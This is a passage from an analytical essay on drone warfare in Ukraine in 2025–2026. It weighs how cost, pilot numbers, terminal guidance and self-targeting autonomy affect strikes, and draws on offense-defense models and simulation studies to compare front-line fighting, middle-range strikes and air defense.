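With 10,000 drones, the number of crews limits the number of sorties, so another 10,000 drones would stay in storage, but doubling the hit rate would double the strikes. With only 3,000 drones, doubling the number of drones has the same effect as doubling the hit rate. Autonomy can also raise the number of sorties by letting each crew fly more drones. If the crews in the first case could fly 12,000 sorties, they would use all 10,000 drones and make 2,000 strikes.

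It is hard to tell whether Ukraine is short of drones or pilots. Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that 200,000 remote-controlled drones are launched there each month, or 2.4 million a year, while Ukraine built about 3.5 million drones in 2025. The difference could mean that Ukraine had more drones than its pilots could fly. But if faults kept a quarter of the drones from taking off, as on Jajcay's team, that would explain most of the gap. The launch figure may count reusable drones several times. The limit probably varies between units, with some short of drones and others short of pilots.

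Autonomy also works partly by making hits cheaper. At a 20 percent hit rate, a $500 drone costs $2,500 per hit. Adding a $100 module that doubles the hit rate reduces this to $1,500. The module would lower the cost per hit as long as it raised the hit rate above 24 percent, so uncertainty about the reported gains matters less to a buyer.

A factory could reach the same $1,500 per hit without any software by cutting the drone's price to $300. The cheaper drone will produce more strikes if money limits the number of drones. But if there are too few pilots, it saves money without adding strikes, whereas the guided drone doubles them. The case for autonomy is therefore strongest where mass production has already left more drones than crews can fly. It also depends partly on low cost, because a guidance computer that cost thousands of dollars would make little sense on a drone that flies once.

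### Drones that choose their own targets

Terminal guidance still requires a person to watch the drone's video and select each target. A drone that selects its own targets removes the need for that person, so the enemy has no pilot to find and attack.

Developers have been slow to reach full autonomy. In 2025 Azhnyuk predicted "singular demos" of it by the end of that year, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*. In October 2026 the drone his company showed NPR still needed a person to pick the target. LB.ua reported that soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade had described more autonomous drones called Bumblebees, made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. The soldiers said these drones could recognize a target, lock on and strike with or without a pilot.

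Ukraine reportedly tested ten self-targeting drones near Chasiv Yar in 2024. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defense minister, also said in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested an entirely autonomous system. If the claim about Chasiv Yar is true, the technology was ready for a trial near the front two years before it drew much public attention. But ten drones are too few to measure how well it works. If seven had hit, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. A trial would also have to show that the drones chose the right targets and that ordinary pilots would have done worse.

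The evidence is better for a Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. A Molniya, a small drone that resembles a model airplane, crashed near a gas station and killed three civilians. Kramer reports that its operators had programmed it to fly to the station and choose its own target there, most likely propane tanks. Ukrainian investigators became suspicious because wreckage from this and other attacks contained small Nvidia computers but no antennas. The software was not encrypted, so they could also see the stored terrain images and the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

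The investigators were Ukrainian officials and experts, but outside evidence supports part of their account. Reporters photographed computers inside two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Bondar called the computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with such systems, and said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

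The Zaporizhzhia attack is good evidence that Russia can build a cheap drone that searches for its own target, but it is little evidence of military value. The drone hit a wall instead of the tanks. People had already chosen the gas station, and since it does not move, an ordinary preprogrammed drone could have hit it too. Kramer does not say how many such drones Russia has sent, so we cannot calculate a hit rate.

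On December 2, 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight with jet-powered drones. *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (NV, 2026) counted 29 drones and nine deaths, while *Ukraine war latest* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) gave 35 and ten. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, said that one set of jammers over the capital blocked GPS and another cut the radio links to drones under direct control, so the drones were relying on their own guidance and hitting essentially "anywhere". He said that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally keeps searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, but that Russia used different software that day. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be* (Stanovych, 2026) reported the same explanation.

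In October, *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) described Russian drones that struck Kyiv precisely while connected to one another by radio. If Beskrestnov is right, jamming had since taken away much of that precision, and autonomy restored only part of it. The drones could still reach a large city and explode there. The damage included four apartment buildings, the National Opera and the German Embassy, which doesn't show that the drones could find a military target on their own.

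Other Ukrainians interpret the attacks differently. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, accused Russia of openly targeting the diplomatic missions of Ukraine's partners, according to a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report. If Russia meant to hit the embassy, the drones were more accurate than Beskrestnov believes. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia is using the city to test and adjust its guidance software. If he is right, the inaccurate strikes reflect an early stage of development rather than the limit of the technology. We can't tell from the damage which interpretation is correct unless we know what each drone was supposed to hit.

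Even inaccurate autonomy can make defense harder. Beskrestnov says that jammers cannot bring down a Shahed or steer it to a safe place. Ukraine makes its own jammers but imports the missiles that work well against these drones. Drones that keep attacking after losing GPS and radio therefore make it more dependent on foreign supplies.

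## Whether attackers or defenders gain, and why

Lower cost and greater autonomy both let an army fly more drones. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) concludes that when attackers and defenders both add forces, the growth can help attackers at first and defenders later. The same technology may therefore favor either side, depending on how much of it the two armies already have.

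### Gaps and saturation

Garfinkel and Dafoe begin with a ground invasion. In their illustration, the attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. The defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. Only so many troops can usefully fight at one point, and that number counts as one unit. Defenders fight from cover, so overcoming one unit of defenders costs the attacker two. At each point it strikes:

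force that breaks through = attackers at the point − 2 × defenders at the point

The table applies this formula to armies of equal size.

| Units on each side | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Total force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Small armies leave gaps, and a larger attacker can push more troops through them. Once the defender has enough troops to hold every point, further growth on both sides no longer helps the attacker. Drones may reduce the number of troops the defender needs for this, because one crew can reach several points without moving. If each defending unit could fight at two points, breakthroughs would stop once each side had 2.5 units, instead of 5.

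Missile defense doesn't follow this pattern. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, then on average 2 missiles in 10 get through, and 20 in 100. Growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors interfere with one another if the defender fires too many. Defensive drones might do better, since they could hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it "plausible but far from certain" that very large numbers would eventually favor the defender against drone swarms.

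If autonomy works mainly by letting each person launch more drones, it affects the balance between offense and defense in the same way as a lower price. Both increase the number of drones, and who gains depends on how close defenders already are to covering everything. Autonomy has a separate effect only if it changes what a given number of drones can do, for example by stopping two interceptors from chasing the same target.

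### Reach and coordination

Two simulation studies from 2026 examine what besides numbers decides a fight between groups of drones. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, most of them at the US Naval Postgraduate School, simulated one swarm flying at a valuable target while another flew out to stop it. Each drone shot at its nearest enemy, and the attackers tried to fly around the defenders. The researchers calculated the attacking swarm's "effective size", which determines how many defenders are needed to beat it.

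Doubling the number of attackers doubled their effective size, but doubling their rate of fire raised it by only about half. The range of the defenders' weapons mattered most. When it was below a critical distance, the attackers' effective size rose 10 to 100 times. A defender who bought cheaper drones with too short a range would need so many more of them that they would probably save no money.

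Longer range can also be worth paying for above that distance. Clark and colleagues consider a planner who faces 50 attackers and can buy defensive drones that either fire twice as fast or have one and a half times the range. By their formula, the planner needs about 99 fast-firing drones or 83 long-range ones, so the long-range drone is the better purchase unless it costs at least about 20 percent more. These results come only from simulated drones. The critical distance probably also depends on how widely the attackers swerve, which the researchers did not vary.

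In *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026), Ross Allen of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US military research center, changed only how the drones coordinated. In the study, 10 to 16 interceptors protect several sites from 8 to 12 intruders, and the defense succeeds only if it stops every intruder. The results below are for intruders that swerve to evade the interceptors.

| How the defenders choose targets | Intruders stopped | Successful defenses |
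|---|---|---|
| Each chases the nearest intruder | 80.2% | 14.6% |
| A coordinator tries to cover every intruder | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| The coordinator also plans for the intruders' best responses | 99.1% | 96.8% |

Most of the gain came from a simple step, spreading the interceptors across all the intruders, which raised the success rate from 14.6 to 94.6 percent. The most advanced method raised it further, to 96.8 percent. This supports the case for autonomy, but a true swarm isn't necessary, because a central computer coordinated the interceptors. Allen also favored the defenders by assuming that they knew where every drone was, were at least as numerous as the intruders, and were faster.

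### The front line

Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, thinks drones currently favor defense, whereas earlier precision weapons generally favored attack. Russian soldiers attacking in 2026 had to cross a zone where drones detected almost any movement and could strike within minutes. He reports in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that they had largely given up attacking in large formations and were advancing in groups of a few soldiers.

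The Institute for the Study of War (ISW, 2026) estimated that Russia took 37.85 square kilometers in July. Ukraine's General Staff put Russian casualties that month at 42,860, or about 1,130 for each square kilometer taken. This was the highest monthly total so far that year. Monthly casualties had risen by 64 percent since February, but Russia was not advancing significantly faster.

Russian casualties then grew further. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, cite a Ukrainian General Staff estimate of 68,104 Russians killed or seriously wounded that month and an ISW estimate that Russia gained just under 20 square kilometers on balance. Jomini of the West (2026), in the independent analyst's newsletter *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, counted a sixth consecutive net Russian loss of territory by the end of November. The two counts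 disagree about who gained ground, but in both the front barely moved. The casualty figures may be too high because they come from Ukraine, but the territorial estimates do not depend on them.

Defenders gained most at the front, and cheap drones flown by people explain much of that gain. Zagorodnyuk says that fully autonomous weapons are still immature and that most of the intelligence behind drone warfare is human. Ukraine's Delta software combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers into one shared picture, so a simple drone often has to carry out only the last step of an attack.

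Drones alone do not explain why Russia did so much worse in 2026 than a year earlier. Both armies already had large numbers of drones in July 2025, when Russia took about 456 square kilometers. Ukrainian counterattacks also regained ground in 2026, which would be surprising if drones made every attack fail. Some of the change must come from Ukraine's advantage over Russia rather than a general advantage of defense over attack.

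The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) gives several reasons for Ukraine's advantage. The price of a 50-kilometer spool of fiber-optic cable rose from about $300 to $2,500, so Russian units could use fewer fiber-optic drones. This supports the view that cost matters, because the drones worked as well as before but cost more. Russia also found only 16 percent of the student pilots it wanted over four months, a shortage that more autonomous drones might have eased. Its decision to centralize drone units, an organizational failure, took drones away from the brigades doing the fighting.

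### Middle strikes

A middle strike is a drone attack on supply lines or bases from tens of kilometers to about 200 kilometers behind the front. Ukraine is the attacker in these strikes, even though it often aims to stop a Russian advance. Drones can therefore help an attacker behind the front and a defender at the front.

One of Ukraine's main weapons for this is the Hornet, a small winged drone made by Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by Eric Schmidt. It carries a five-kilogram warhead up to about 200 kilometers. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported on September 2 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Both claims come from one unnamed defense source.

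Ukraine could afford this because a Hornet costs about $5,000. The Kyiv Independent puts the price of a Russian Lancet X-51, which has a similar range and warhead, at about $68,000, or about 14 times as much.

The campaign was already affecting Russian supplies by May. President Zelensky said Ukraine was making twice as many strikes beyond 20 kilometers as in March and four times as many as in February. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, said the Russians had moved depots from 60–80 kilometers behind the front to 100–120 kilometers or more, and some units had cut diesel use by up to 20 percent. If a depot moves from 70 to 110 kilometers away, a truck's round trip grows from 140 to 220 kilometers. A truck that spends all its time driving then delivers 36 percent less, and each trip exposes it to drones for longer.

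Military journalist David Axe argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that AI-assisted middle-strike drones "may prove to be a decisive development". He says that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described, and that Ukraine can now use this guidance to attack the supplies that the whole front depends on.

One alternative explanation is that Ukraine bought several times as many drones in 2026 as a year earlier. More drones would produce more strikes even if each was no more accurate. But numbers alone cannot explain how a drone hits a moving truck 160 kilometers behind the front, because either software or a pilot with a working link has to steer it.

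Ukraine has such a link in Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, which is almost impossible to jam. ISW reports that Zelensky asked President Trump for wider Starlink access over Russia so that Ukrainian drones could attack moving targets there. He would have had less reason to ask if AI guidance alone were enough to hit those targets.

SpaceX cut off Russia's unauthorized use of Starlink in early February 2026, just before the strikes increased. The loss hurt Russia's drone operations and may have slowed its response to Ukrainian attacks, but it did not give Ukraine more drones or make its drones more accurate. The cutoff therefore explains Russia's trouble at the front better than it explains the damage to Russian supply lines. By the end of July, a Russian substitute called Rassvet was providing connections over Ukraine for 60 to 90 minutes at a time.

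The timing is also a reason not to give AI-guided strikes too much credit for Russia's slowdown. Russia was already advancing slowly in February, before the strikes began hitting supply convoys relentlessly in the spring, and its pace hardly changed between February and July.

Later events fit Axe's claim better. NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) reported that ISW judged Russia to have lost the initiative across the theater, in a second straight month of losing more ground than it gained. Damage to supplies can take months to weaken an army, so a delayed effect is plausible. Heavy casualties and a shortage of pilots could also have caused Russia to lose the initiative.

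Attackers clearly gained in middle strikes, and of the three contests, this one best supports the case for autonomy. But the Hornet is both cheap and guided, and neither Axe nor Rozouvan compares its hit rate with and without AI, so we can't say how much of the gain came from the software.

### Air defense

Ukraine defends its cities partly with interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight. A Sting interceptor costs about $2,300, while even a basic Shahed is believed to cost at least $35,000, according to the Kyiv Independent. Ukraine could use 15 Stings to stop one Shahed and still spend slightly less than Russia.

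On May 13 and 14, Russia launched 1,567 attack drones, and the Ukrainian Air Force reported that it shot down or suppressed 94 percent of them. Interceptor drones brought down about 30 percent, so guns, jammers and other weapons still stopped most of the drones.

Ukrainian companies are also adding terminal guidance to interceptors. *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* (2026) reports that the Litavr interceptor drone's guidance system can lock on to a target up to 2 kilometers away. Every Litavr built since March 2026 has this system. The manufacturer kept the price at 83,000 hryvnias, roughly $2,000, by accepting a smaller profit. The article gives no hit rates, so the benefit of the guidance remains unclear.

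Defenders were winning by late spring. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) found in *A war of drones* that Russian launches fell noticeably after May, when Ukrainian interceptors were destroying large numbers of drones. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine stopped began to fall. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that the faster drones can cut the time a mobile gun crew has to react from about a minute to six seconds. In Allen's simulation, the defenders had the advantage in speed.

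Ukraine has since become better at stopping jet drones. It stopped about 55 percent of the 2,730 launched in September, and on December 6 its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said the rate was 80 percent (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). He also said Ukraine stops 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather.

The shoot-down rate has risen, but the number of drones that get through has not fallen by a similar amount. Vivdych (2026) counted 255 jet drones that Ukraine failed to shoot down in one week of late November, in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. The totals below are approximate and calculated from the percentages.

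| Period | Jet drones launched per week | Shot down | Not shot down per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026, average | 640 | 55% | 290 |
| One week in late November 2026 | 1,100 | 77% | 255 |

If Russia had kept launching 640 drones a week, only about 150 of them would have escaped at the November rate. Russia offset most of Ukraine's improvement by launching more, much as one would expect from Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile example. Some of the drones that escaped may still have missed their targets.

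Cheap interceptors are only part of the reason for the 80 percent rate. Drapatyi said F-16 fighters bring down 40 percent of the jet drones, and Ukraine struggles to get enough air-to-air missiles for the F-16s. Low cost explains the defenders' success against ordinary Shaheds much better than their partial recovery against jet drones.

Russia gained in the summer mainly by making its drones faster and then launching them in large numbers. The gain did not depend on making them cheaper or more autonomous. Zelensky claims that Russian internal documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

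### Countermeasures, skill and organization

Some analysts doubt that either low cost or autonomy decides who gains. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) studied whether drones can defeat modern air defenses that link many radars and weapons. They disputed the claim by supporters of drones that small, slow, low-flying aircraft are hard to detect. They found that small size reduces detection range only a little, that operators can adjust radars that ignore slow objects, and that placing radars on masts, hills or aircraft helps them see low-flying drones. They also warned against assuming that drones will improve while air defenses stay the same.

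Their study covered only drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, so its findings don't directly cover FPV drones or Hornets. They also assumed an advanced air defense network, which many armies lack or cannot keep supplied with missiles. Their general point about countermeasures still applies to smaller drones.

Layton Mandle of the US Army War College argues in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (2026) that drones have not revolutionized war, because they have not decided its outcome, countermeasures keep improving, and people still have to control them. One piece of evidence is that FPV drones reportedly destroy only 10 to 15 percent of vehicles in Ukraine and usually hit them after mines or missiles have stopped them.

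The War College's website dates the article August 31, 2026, but Mandle appears to have written it around the start of 2025, because it treats peace talks in 2025 as still to come. It cites predictions that the talks would probably leave Russia with a costly victory, but the war continued and Russia's advance nearly stopped. Preventing an enemy from winning is a strategic effect, even if it doesn't end the war. Mandle also thinks fully autonomous swarms could be revolutionary, so the article supports the case for autonomy in future drones but rejects it for those then in use.

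Zagorodnyuk and Mandle disagree about whether a revolution is under way, but both stress organization. In most Ukrainian units, drone operators help modify their drones, and units have their own repair shops and stocks of parts. Zagorodnyuk thinks an army gains an advantage by shortening the time between learning something in combat and using an improved drone. Low prices make this easier, since an army can replace a $500 drone more readily than an expensive missile.

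Air defense gives this view its strongest support. Within a year, Ukraine built cheap interceptors, Russia answered with jets, and Ukraine responded with new interceptors and fighter aircraft. Each advantage lasted only until the other side adapted. But Ukraine's interceptors were an effective countermeasure because they were cheap, so adaptation better explains why advantages end than how they arise.

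Evidence from the front partly supports the view, because Russia's trouble recruiting pilots and reorganizing its drone units helped Ukraine. Evidence from middle strikes supports it least. Russia's main response by May was to move its depots back, which protected the supplies but made them harder to deliver to the troops.
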